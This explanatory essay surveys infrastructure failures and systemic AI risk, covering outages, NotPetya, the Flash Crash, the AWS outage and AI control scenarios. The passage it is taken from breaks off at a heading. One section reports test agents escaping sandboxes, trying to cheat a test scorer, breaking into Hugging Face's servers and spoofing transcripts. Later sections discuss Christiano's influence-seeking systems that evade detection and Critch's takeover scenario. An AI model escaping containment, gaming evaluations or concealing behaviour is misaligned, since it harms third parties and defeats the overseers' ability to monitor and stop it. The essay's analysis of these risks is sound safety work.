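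Staff in British hospitals and GP surgeries lost access to email and other systems they used to share patient information. Microsoft and the FAA do not appear to have caused each other's problems, so the week's problems were not a cascade across organisations. People looked instead for something the organisations had in common.

### Hurried patches, or a coincidence

Many officials and security experts pointed to patches, which are software updates that fix security flaws. In their view, AI tools have made flaws quick and cheap to find, so suppliers issue many more patches and customers rush to install them. The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, according to a count by the security firm Qualys, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company tests defences by attacking them, says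 that emergency patches often reach core systems within hours and without full testing.

To illustrate the effect of volume with invented numbers, suppose each patch has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious outage. The chance that at least one does so is about 6% with 60 patches and about 70% with 1,200. The real increase would be smaller, because suppliers bundle many fixes together and few organisations need all of them.

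The explanation fits some of that week's failures better than others. The two largest, at the FAA and Microsoft, do not look like the result of patches rushed out in November. The FAA's contractor was replacing a communication line, not fixing a security flaw. Microsoft's defect did arrive with a fix, but in July, and it lay dormant for more than three months.

The outages at JPMorgan Chase and the NSA are better candidates. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that banks and the agency linked outages to hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, repeats the claim as fact. The public explanations were a software bug and routine maintenance. These fit the claim, since a patch can contain a bug and installing patches is maintenance, but they also fit many other causes. The head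 of the US bank regulator called JPMorgan's outage "an isolated incident".

Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton attributed the outages to organisations patching and upgrading old systems. Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) reports that he also testified that nothing so far indicated the outages were related. Both statements can be true, because many organisations under the same pressure may each install a different patch and suffer a different fault. This isn't a common-mode failure in the strict sense, because the organisations need not share a flawed component.

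The other reading is that the week was fairly ordinary and the ground stop made people notice the rest. Rob Karas, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said on 18 November that his team had compared the previous week's network outages with those of the 52 weeks before and found them "up a little bit" but not significantly (MeriTalk, 2026).

That is the only count anyone offered, and it deserves more weight than impressions do, but it has limits. It counted failures, so an outage that grounded a nation's aircraft may have counted the same as a minor one. If "last week" meant the calendar week that ended on 15 November, the count also did not include the outages at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. A comparison with the previous year can show whether one week stood out, but not whether patching had been causing more outages all year.

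T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, called a pure coincidence "statistically improbable". Whether he is right depends on how common such outages are, and he gave no average. If failures big enough for the national news happen independently at an average of two a week, six or more will fall in the same week about once every 60 weeks. If the average is one a week, that will happen about once every 32 years. News coverage also affects the count, because after a ground stop, editors may run a story about a hotel company's booking system that they would have ignored a month earlier.

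The two biggest failures probably had separate causes, and it is unclear whether patching contributed to the others. None of the evidence suggests that an AI system took the services down. Microsoft ruled out the use of AI tools as a cause, and Duffy said the FAA's new AI software had played no role.

### CrowdStrike and the staged rollout

A true common-mode failure had occurred two years earlier, on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update contained a rule that referred to a 21st piece of data when the program had been given only 20. Because the software ran in the innermost layer of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

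Microsoft estimated that a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Business Standard, but it included computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time.

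The standard remedy is a staged rollout. The supplier sends an update first to its own machines, then to perhaps 1% of customers, then to 10%, and finally to everyone. It waits between stages and stops if computers start to fail. If CrowdStrike had first sent this update to a random 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A short wait would have been enough, since the fault appeared immediately. CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it had sent this kind of update to everyone at once because these updates were meant to counter new attacks quickly.

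That reason has become more pressing. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and Google warned in November 2026 that some attackers now use AI to study updates and build attacks automatically. Each day of delay protects customers from a bad patch but leaves most of them exposed to the flaw that the patch is meant to fix. One compromise is to rush only the urgent patches. Attackers are known to have used 1,363 of the about 100,000 flaws made public in 2026, or roughly 1.4%, but nobody can tell in advance exactly which flaws they will use.

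Staging also works only if the fault appears early and on the machines that receive the change first. Microsoft's July change spread around the world over several weeks with no visible harm. Microsoft had tested it with different traffic and on less powerful hardware, but the defect was worst on newer machines with more processor cores.

A staged rollout limits the damage only if a machine that has the change cannot harm those that don't. A bad update at one hospital, for example, leaves the next hospital's computers running. The FAA's routers were installed at one site after another, which is a kind of staged rollout, and 68 successes would normally justify continuing. But the sites shared a network, and one bad router disturbed 17 control centres. A shared network therefore needs barriers as well as stages, such as a limit on how many messages any site can send.

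### NotPetya

Attackers can use the same channels as suppliers. On 27 June 2017, computers across Ukraine began displaying ransom demands. The demands were a disguise. The program, which researchers named NotPetya, scrambled disks in a way that no payment could reverse. The US and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military.

The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used to file their taxes, and hidden their code in its updates, which customers then installed. Those customers included the local offices of multinational companies, so the attack began inside many foreign firms' own networks.

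It spread from there by two routes. One used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched in March, so it worked only on computers whose owners had not installed the patch. The other collected passwords from an infected computer and used them to log in to others on the same network. A fully patched computer could therefore still be infected if one unpatched computer on its network held the right password. The program did not check which country it was in, and company networks cross borders, so within hours it had reached offices and ports far from Ukraine.

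Maersk, the Danish company that was then the world's largest container shipping line, became the best-known victim of NotPetya. The attack disrupted 17 of its 76 port terminals, and the company had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, Maersk also nearly lost its records of who could use its network, which would have been harder to replace. About 150 servers around the world held these records and continuously copied one another, so each served as a backup for the rest. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a local power cut had taken offline before the attack.

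Maersk's copies were poor backups against NotPetya because they all shared the weakness it exploited. Maersk was left with a recent copy that no network could reach only by luck, but companies can keep one deliberately.

Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million. The US drug company Merck, a separate firm from the German Merck that made the car-paint pigment, lost about $870 million, according to Greenberg. A White House estimate put the worldwide total at more than $10 billion, or about 0.01% of the world's economic output that year. Maersk's chairman later said that staff had kept about 80% of its normal volume moving by improvising without their computers. NotPetya is good evidence that an attack can spread far beyond its target. Large companies recovered from it within weeks, but the suppliers, banks and power grids around them still worked.

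### Attackers with AI tools

Marcus Rogers, who directs a computer forensics laboratory at Purdue University, concluded from the November outages that if a tiny human error can cause this much trouble, a targeted attack should be able to cause it even more easily. He is right that an attacker has some advantages over an accident. Microsoft's outage needed three conditions to coincide by chance, whereas someone who knew of the defect could have waited for the daily peak. An attacker can also target the backups first, so that they are more likely to fail when they are needed.

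The comparison doesn't account for the difficulty of getting access. The technician in El Dorado had permission to connect equipment to the FAA's network, but an outsider would first have to break in. Several official bodies warned in 2026 that AI is making break-ins easier.

On 13 November, the day of the ground stop, the FBI issued an advisory about ARTEX, a freely available tool that uses a language model to automate many steps of an intrusion. Its developers built it for authorised security tests. The FBI said that various attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, energy, health care, telecommunications and other sectors. Three days later, Google's threat analysts reported that attackers had used tools of this kind in live intrusions with little human involvement.

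India's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) described a campaign to steal money in which AI-driven tools cut the time between the first break-in and the damage from days to a few hours. A bank that takes a day to notice an intruder and lock its accounts could have stopped some of the slower thefts. To stop an attack that lasts four hours, it needs someone on watch at night or a system that locks accounts automatically. Automation by attackers thus pushes defenders towards tighter coupling, because people would no longer have time to check each decision.

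CERT-In also reported that some AI agents had exceeded the authority their operators gave them, which is a different problem from people using AI in attacks.

Karas said that in one of CISA's tests, an AI system gained the ability to run commands on the target computer, and that three testers with 60 years of experience between them could not work out how.

These statements show that attackers use AI and that it saves them time, but not how often the attacks succeed. None describes a long loss of power or water. Hackers have attacked physical equipment, including Ukraine's power grid in 2015. In October 2026, they took control of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food and starting fires. The Los Angeles Times does not say whether the supermarket attackers used AI.

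Defenders also have AI tools, and Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, argues that AI is more useful to them than to attackers because it helps them find and fix flaws first. That may be true for a large bank that has staff to install the fixes. A small water company may receive as many patches but have nobody to test them, and railways and energy companies cannot easily switch off their systems to install them. The advantage therefore probably varies a good deal between organisations, and the essential services with the fewest staff may benefit last.

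### A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere

In a war, an enemy can destroy a power grid by bombing its power stations and substations. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere could also damage a grid through an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of electric and magnetic fields that drives unwanted currents through wires and equipment. Its blast and heat would not harm anyone on the ground.

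The pulse has three parts, which engineers call E1, E2 and E3:

- **E1** lasts less than a millionth of a second. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which produces an intense radio pulse. It can damage electronics, including the relays that detect faults on power lines and disconnect them. Many ordinary surge protectors react too slowly to stop it.
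- **E2** resembles the effect of lightning, and protection against lightning helps to block it.
- **E3** lasts for minutes. The explosion pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside, and as the field moves, it creates a weak voltage along the ground that adds up over long distances.

E1 reaches everything within sight of the explosion. An explosion at a height of 400 kilometres would reach a circle with a radius of about 2,200 kilometres, enough to cover most of the mainland United States, although the pulse would not be equally strong throughout the circle.

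E3 is the greater danger to transformers, the machines that raise and lower voltage. A field of 10 volts per kilometre would put 3,000 volts across a line 300 kilometres long. That voltage would drive a nearly steady current through transformers designed for alternating current. Their iron cores can then no longer carry the magnetic field properly, so the transformers heat up and absorb reactive power. If enough transformers do this, they can lower the voltage until the grid collapses, whereas the Spanish grid collapsed because its voltage was too high.

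Solar storms have a similar effect. The best real example is the storm of March 1989, which shut down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without electricity. Power returned to most of them within nine hours.

Direct evidence about nuclear pulses comes mainly from tests in 1962. The United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and some streetlights went out in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Soviet tests over Kazakhstan damaged a long telephone line and caused a fire at a power station. Grids then had far fewer delicate electronics. Nobody has tested a burst over a modern grid, so every estimate of what would happen now relies on models and on laboratory tests of individual devices.

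The EMP Commission, which the US Congress set up to assess the threat, warned in its 2008 report on critical infrastructure that one burst could shut down a large part of the exposed grid almost at once. It expected E1 to damage control equipment in many places at the same time and E3 to destroy large transformers, which manufacturers typically needed a year or more to replace. The blackout could then last months or longer, and the commission thought many people might die.

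A three-year study by EPRI, the electricity research institute, published in 2019, reached a milder conclusion. It found that a single burst could cause a voltage collapse across several states but probably not a nationwide blackout. Earlier in this work, EPRI had estimated that only 3 to 14 large transformers, depending on the burst's location, were at risk of overheating. E3 would be too brief to ruin most of them. EPRI expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts if grid owners had already protected their equipment against E1.

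They agree that a burst could black out a large region, but disagree about how much equipment it would destroy, and so about whether engineers would have to restart the grid or rebuild it.

The commission and EPRI differ partly because they assumed different field strengths. In 2017 the commission recommended that planners prepare for an E3 field of up to 85 volts per kilometre, a figure based on the Soviet tests and well above the one EPRI used. A stronger field would overheat more transformers and spread the voltage collapse further. Much of the relevant weapons data is secret, so outsiders cannot easily check which figure is more realistic.

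The two studies also differed in scope. EPRI concentrated on the high-voltage transmission grid, while the commission also considered power stations, telecommunications, fuel and other services, and gave more weight to their dependence on one another. Crews would struggle to restart the grid if the pulse had disabled their telephones and the controls of the power stations, even if few transformers had burned out. EPRI has the better evidence about transformers because it modelled how quickly individual designs heat up, but it did not show that everything needed for a restart would survive.

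Both organisations had some reason to favour the conclusions they reached. EPRI gets much of its money from electricity companies, which would have to pay for protection, and several members of the commission went on to campaign for it. EPRI's condition about E1 matters more than either motive, because its reassuring estimate of the recovery time applies to a grid whose owners have already installed the protection, not to an unprotected one.

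## Breakdowns that machines cause

A technician set off the November ground stop, and attackers launched NotPetya. A machine can also start a breakdown by doing something that nobody ordered. The distinction between breakdowns started by people and by machines is not sharp, because people still build the machine and decide what it may do. But it matters, because a person at the controls may notice that something is wrong and stop.

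Machines can trigger a breakdown in three ways. Automated systems can interact badly even when each follows its rules. An AI agent can exceed the authority its operators gave it. Or many AI systems that society has come to rely on could fail together. The first two have caused well-documented incidents, while joint failure on that scale is still a prediction.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, then partly recovered to end the day 348 points down. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the fall together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the summary of their report.

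Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. Orders waiting to buy the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 pm. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

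Such a rule makes a large seller go slowly in a quiet market, but it goes wrong when volume rises without new buyers arriving. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so they soon sold them again, and then began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. If two such firms pass the same 1,000 contracts between them ten times in a minute, they add 10,000 to the volume, and the program sells 900 more contracts in the next minute, although no new buyers have appeared.

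In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell 1.7% in those seconds, after falling about 3% in the previous four minutes.

At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange ended the fall by halting trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to rise.

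The seller's program kept running until about 2:51 pm. It sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes while the price was rising. So the crash resulted from both heavy selling and a shortage of buyers, and the pause gave buyers time to come back.

Pauses did harm in the market for individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell these shares had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each firm's precaution was sensible, but many stopped at about the same time. Some switched to manual trading and could not keep up, because orders had increased nearly tenfold. Almost nobody was left to trade with, so some orders went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades.

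*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded from trading records that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. The regulators agreed, but their account of the trigger drew partly on the same team's early analysis, so it is not independent confirmation. The official report also did not consider Navinder Sarao, a British trader whom US prosecutors charged only in 2015 with manipulating the same market by placing orders he never meant to have filled. He pleaded guilty, though experts still dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

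Kirilenko and colleagues think events like the Flash Crash probably do little harm to financial markets' ability to function. One reason is that an exchange can cancel bad trades afterwards, whereas a power company cannot reverse the damage to a burned-out transformer. The crash therefore shows how quickly such a loop can form, but it is weak evidence about how long the damage would last in a physical system.

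### The AWS outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other businesses. Late on 19 October 2025, its DynamoDB database became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region, and other services then failed. According to *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring firm ThousandEyes, the disruption lasted over 15 hours and affected services including Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat.

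The fault was in software that maintains the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory computers use to turn a name into numerical addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for where DynamoDB's traffic should go. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put these plans into the directory. They run independently in separate locations so that the work can continue if one fails.

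That night they interfered with one another:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans. A second Enactor applied the latest and started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans that are much older.
3. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, although it was now the one in use, and the database's addresses vanished from the directory.
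5. The deletion left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

AWS ran several Enactors for reliability. One replaced a new list of addresses with an old one just as another was deleting old lists. Both followed their rules, but no addresses were left. The fault required two Enactors, so it is a good small example of Perrow's point that safety features can interact.

Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the directory by 2:25 am. By then, the outage had disrupted other automated processes. AWS also rents out virtual computers, which run on its physical servers. A management program has to renew a "lease" on each server before the server can start a new virtual computer. Renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases had expired across the region. When the database returned, the program had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before it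 could finish, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which cleared the queues.

New virtual computers then started before their network settings reached them. An automatic health check treated the missing connections as failures. It removed working equipment from service, restored it when the next check succeeded, and then removed it again. These changes overloaded the health checks, which triggered an automatic switch that removed more capacity. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 am by disabling the switch.

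Customers also could not open a support case for almost three hours. AWS had designed its support site to bypass the account system if that system stopped responding, but it returned incorrect responses instead.

The outage was a cascade inside AWS and a common-mode failure for its customers. Slack and Snapchat, for example, failed because both relied on AWS, not because one brought down the other. But virtual computers that were already running kept working, and customers who had copies of their data in other regions could still reach those copies.

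The Flash Crash moved too fast for a person to have chosen the right moment for a five-second pause in trading. The trouble at AWS lasted for hours, and people ended it by slowing automated processes down or switching them off. They could do this because they understood the system well enough to work out which part to stop. AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them, so it evidently had another way to manage its directory in the meantime. A company without such staff, or without another way to do the work, would have found the same fault much harder to end.

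### The Hugging Face incident

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, environments meant to be cut off from the internet, and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

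The sandboxes shared one internal service, which supplied software packages. Agents used it to leave messages for one another and exploited its flaws to reach the internet. There they found Hugging Face users' login credentials, already publicly exposed, which helped them get into Hugging Face's own servers. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI calls it an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

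Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack.

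The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Early news reports had said they were looking for the test's answers. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes in a summary of the findings that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was fairly cautiously exploring what it could do.

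OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour long before it learned of the break-in. The dates below come from OpenAI, except the 13 July date for Hugging Face's action, which comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving notes for one another in the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time an internal team sees some of this behaviour |
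| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the message board, and they let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of the service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
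| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |

OpenAI therefore did not learn what its agents had done until nine days after the break-in began, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. The agents' speed was part of the difficulty. Dubach counts about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds.

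The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code and took some private data. Both companies had to replace compromised credentials or rebuild systems. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its products or customer data.

None of this came close to disrupting an essential service. Hugging Face matters to software developers, but people don't depend on it for water or heat. To stop a town's water supply, similar agents would need a route from the internet to the equipment that runs the pumps, enough knowledge of that equipment to disable it, and a task that gave them some reason to interfere with it. The waterworks staff would also have to be unable to run the pumps by hand.

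Still, the agents had gained enough control to change how some of Hugging Face's computing systems ran, so they could probably have shut machines down. An outage would not have helped with their task, but that is weak protection because it might help with the next one. The agents had also already caused one outage unintentionally, on 4 July, when their heavy use of OpenAI's package service made it unavailable. For an essential service, such side effects may be a more realistic danger than deliberate sabotage by an agent.

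### Christiano's correlated automation failure

In the Hugging Face incident, people who did not depend on the agents could switch them off. In "What failure looks like" (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers what might happen if society could not do without its AI systems. He rejects the familiar picture of one malicious superintelligence that seizes power by surprise.

The essay has two parts. In one, AI makes people better at achieving whatever they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and they gradually lose their hold on what they care about, such as safety. In the other, many AI systems fail at about the same time, which Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". His argument for it has roughly six premises:

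1. **Capability.** Machine learning will produce systems that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach goals.
2. **Selection.** Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that aimed to expand its own influence would also score well, because good performance is a way to gain influence. The scores could not distinguish it from a system with the intended goal.
3. **Frequency.** Training will produce some systems of this kind. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target.
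4. **Detection.** People will fail to weed these systems out. They will correct the failures they can see, which leaves the systems that behave well under inspection.
5. **Dependence.** Society will hand over so much work that it could not recover if many systems failed together.
6. **Shock.** Once recovery is impossible, influence-seeking systems no longer gain from behaving well. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then makes a few systems fail. This changes conditions for others, which fail in turn.

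The Hugging Face incident supports the premise about capability, because the agents got round one obstacle after another for days. It also gives some support to the premise about selection, because agents that learned to fool the scorer could have earned high marks without solving the test. But cheating on a test is different from having a lasting aim to gain power, and neither OpenAI nor the investigators' published summary attributes such an aim to the agents. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and his claims about frequency, detection and dependence rest on judgement.

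The last premise combines two mechanisms that need different evidence. In one, systems with hidden aims stop cooperating when doing so serves those aims. In the other, systems without hidden aims work badly in conditions unlike those they were trained on. For example, a port closure could cause a supermarket's food-ordering system, trained on ordinary weeks, to place erratic orders. The system that schedules the lorries, which was not trained on such orders, might then send lorries to the wrong depots. The shelves would empty, and the next food orders would be even more erratic.

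This kind of accidental breakdown requires no assumption about what AI systems are aiming at. The Flash Crash and the AWS outage are small precedents, so there is better evidence for it than for a breakdown caused by AI systems with hidden aims. It should also be easier to recover from, because a system that fails by accident does not work against the people repairing it.

Recent expert work mostly describes the danger without measuring it. Grey and Segerie include cascading failures across connected infrastructure among the systemic risks of AI, by which they mean unintended threats that arise from its integration into society. "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists network effects and destabilising dynamics among seven factors that could make groups of AI systems dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures could become correlated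 if essential institutions share models, infrastructure or decision processes, but add that this alone would not establish an existential outcome.

Researchers could test part of this question by giving AI systems from different suppliers the same unusual conditions, such as a simulated port closure, and counting how often they make the same mistake. They could then let the systems respond to one another and see whether the errors grow or die away. A simulation would not establish how a real economy would behave, but it would quantify one step in the chain Christiano describes.

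### Losing services and losing influence

In the first part of Christiano's essay, people gradually lose their say over where society is going, but society does not collapse. Food still reaches the shops, and people may even be richer.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, tells a longer story of this type in "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021). Companies adopt software that assists managers, then let it replace them, because automated firms work faster and win more business. These firms trade increasingly with one another in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, until they form a self-sufficient network that Critch calls a production web. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, and courts find no harm to consumers. They also stop using ordinary banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators lose track of what they do. By the time people realise that the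 firms' goals do not include human survival, the firms are too widespread, too well defended and too necessary to stop. Their activities slowly use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

No machine in the story malfunctions. Firms replace their human managers because a firm that kept them would lose customers to one that did not. That competitive pressure is real, but the outcome also depends on every government letting the web grow until nobody can cut off its land, licences or electricity. A state could shut down a firm's sites without understanding its software. Critch thinks governments would act too late, which may be right, but it is a political judgement that the story does not test.

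Services work better than ever for most of the production web story. It meets the definition of collapse used here only near the end, when people start to lose food and water.

Suppose an AI system sets the prices for a town's water and decides which pipes to repair. If it breaks and the taps run dry for good, the town has lost a service. The town has lost influence if the council can no longer understand, change or replace the system, even if the taps run perfectly. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term permanent human disempowerment for an irreversible loss of influence by humanity as a whole, and note that it could happen while people survive and prosper. They add that delegating decisions is not enough to cause it, because people may keep the right to decide and the ability to replace the system.

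People who can no longer run a service without an AI system can also lose control of that system. If a council cannot run the waterworks without its AI system, it can regain control only by switching off the water. It may then leave the system alone, even if the system is running the town badly, or it may switch the system off and cause the loss of water it feared.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh divides these scenarios into decisive and accumulative risks in "Two Types of AI Existential Risk", which first appeared in 2024. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that interact, including manipulation, security threats, mass surveillance, loss of trust and economic disruption. These harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse.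 The fragile world hypothesis describes an accumulative risk, as does Christiano's joint failure, in which dependence builds up over a long time before a sudden end.

Harms accumulate only if society repairs them more slowly than new ones arrive. Suppose that AI-related incidents destroy 5% of a country's original emergency capacity each year, and the country rebuilds only 3%. After 12 years it will have lost nearly a quarter of that capacity, perhaps without any one year looking alarming. Kasirzadeh argues that a collapse could build up slowly like this, but she does not measure the rate of damage or of repair.

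Grey and Segerie adopt the same distinction. The accumulative risks they list are the erosion of shared knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, the lock-in of present values, and enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. Most of these concern influence more than services. Enfeeblement threatens both, because it includes the loss of skills that can make a fallback unusable.

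### Warnings, variety and prevention

Small failures usually come before large ones, and people learn from them. Five weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC approved a trial that automatically paused trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. AWS is adding safeguards to each of the processes that failed. If AI systems can fail together, one would expect minor joint failures first.

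The Hugging Face incident is a mixed case for this objection. A warning helps only if it reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to act. OpenAI received several warnings and acted on some of them, but on 27 June staff decided that the test did not need to stop (also reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In early July, OpenAI removed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its tests, and agents found a new way out the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents at the time did not see the significance of the messages between agents.

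According to noze, 7% of the agent transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed, so an operator who relied only on the written record could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the underlying problem as a gap, G, between what AI systems can do and what people can understand, monitor and stop:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

If the systems' capabilities grow faster than people's control over them, the gap widens, and lessons from last year's failures may not be enough for this year's systems. The formula is only shorthand. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, and a widening gap does not prove that control has become inadequate.

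In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That judgement would be correct if future systems hid their behaviour until nobody could stop them, as Christiano fears. A lack of warnings can't refute his fear, because systems that hid their behaviour would give none. The accidental version of his scenario is easier to check, because systems that fail by accident have no reason to wait for the worst moment.

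Variety also offers protection, because hospitals, banks and power companies buy different software and use it for different tasks, so one flaw is unlikely to disable them all. How much this helps depends on suppliers' market shares and spare capacity. If ten suppliers each serve a tenth of the market and one fails, the other nine can replace it by doing about 11% more work. If a supplier with 40% of the market fails, the rest would have to do about 67% more, and few businesses keep that much spare capacity.

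AI development may not be moving towards more variety. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that a few leading models and datasets dominate the field, though it takes this from earlier work and its subject is the environment. Different businesses can also depend on the same service, as Slack and Snapchat did on AWS, and so can separate sandboxes, as OpenAI's did on the package service.

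Machines also prevent breakdowns, and a fair assessment has to count those too. AWS says that the automation behind its October failure is crucial for handling hardware faults and adding capacity. An automatic pause in trading ended the fall in the E-Mini. More automatic switching in Spain would probably have made the 2025 blackout less likely. Prevented failures rarely make the news, and AWS doesn't report how many there were, so readers can't tell from its account whether this automation has caused more disruption than it has prevented.

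After its outage, AWS kept its automatic health checks, which find broken equipment faster than people can, but it is adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when its checks fail. With the limit, the checks can still remove a broken machine within moments, but a false alarm can no longer remove too many healthy ones before an engineer has time to look.

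## How reliance on automation removes the fallback

Having time to step in only helps if the engineer still knows how to run the system without the automation and has the means to do so. Automation can erode that skill by working well, because people rarely practise a task that a machine almost always does for them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

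Bainbridge points out that an operator's skills fade without use. When a chemical plant has to move to a new temperature, a practised operator makes a few adjustments and the temperature settles smoothly, while a novice overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a novice. Operators usually take over from the machine because something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

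The operator may also not know what the plant has been doing. In manually run plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from an automated system in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard, because even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

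Doctors who use AI have a similar difficulty. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez describes small experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Wrong suggestions misled even doctors with training in AI.

In 1983, many of the operators supervising automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge worried that the plants depended on skills that later operators would never acquire. *Brainrot* (2026), a position paper on AI and deskilling, raises the same concern about people who learn a skill with an AI assistant. In research it describes, these learners understood concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the assistant passively.

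Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice with real faults.

### Fewer failures, but worse ones

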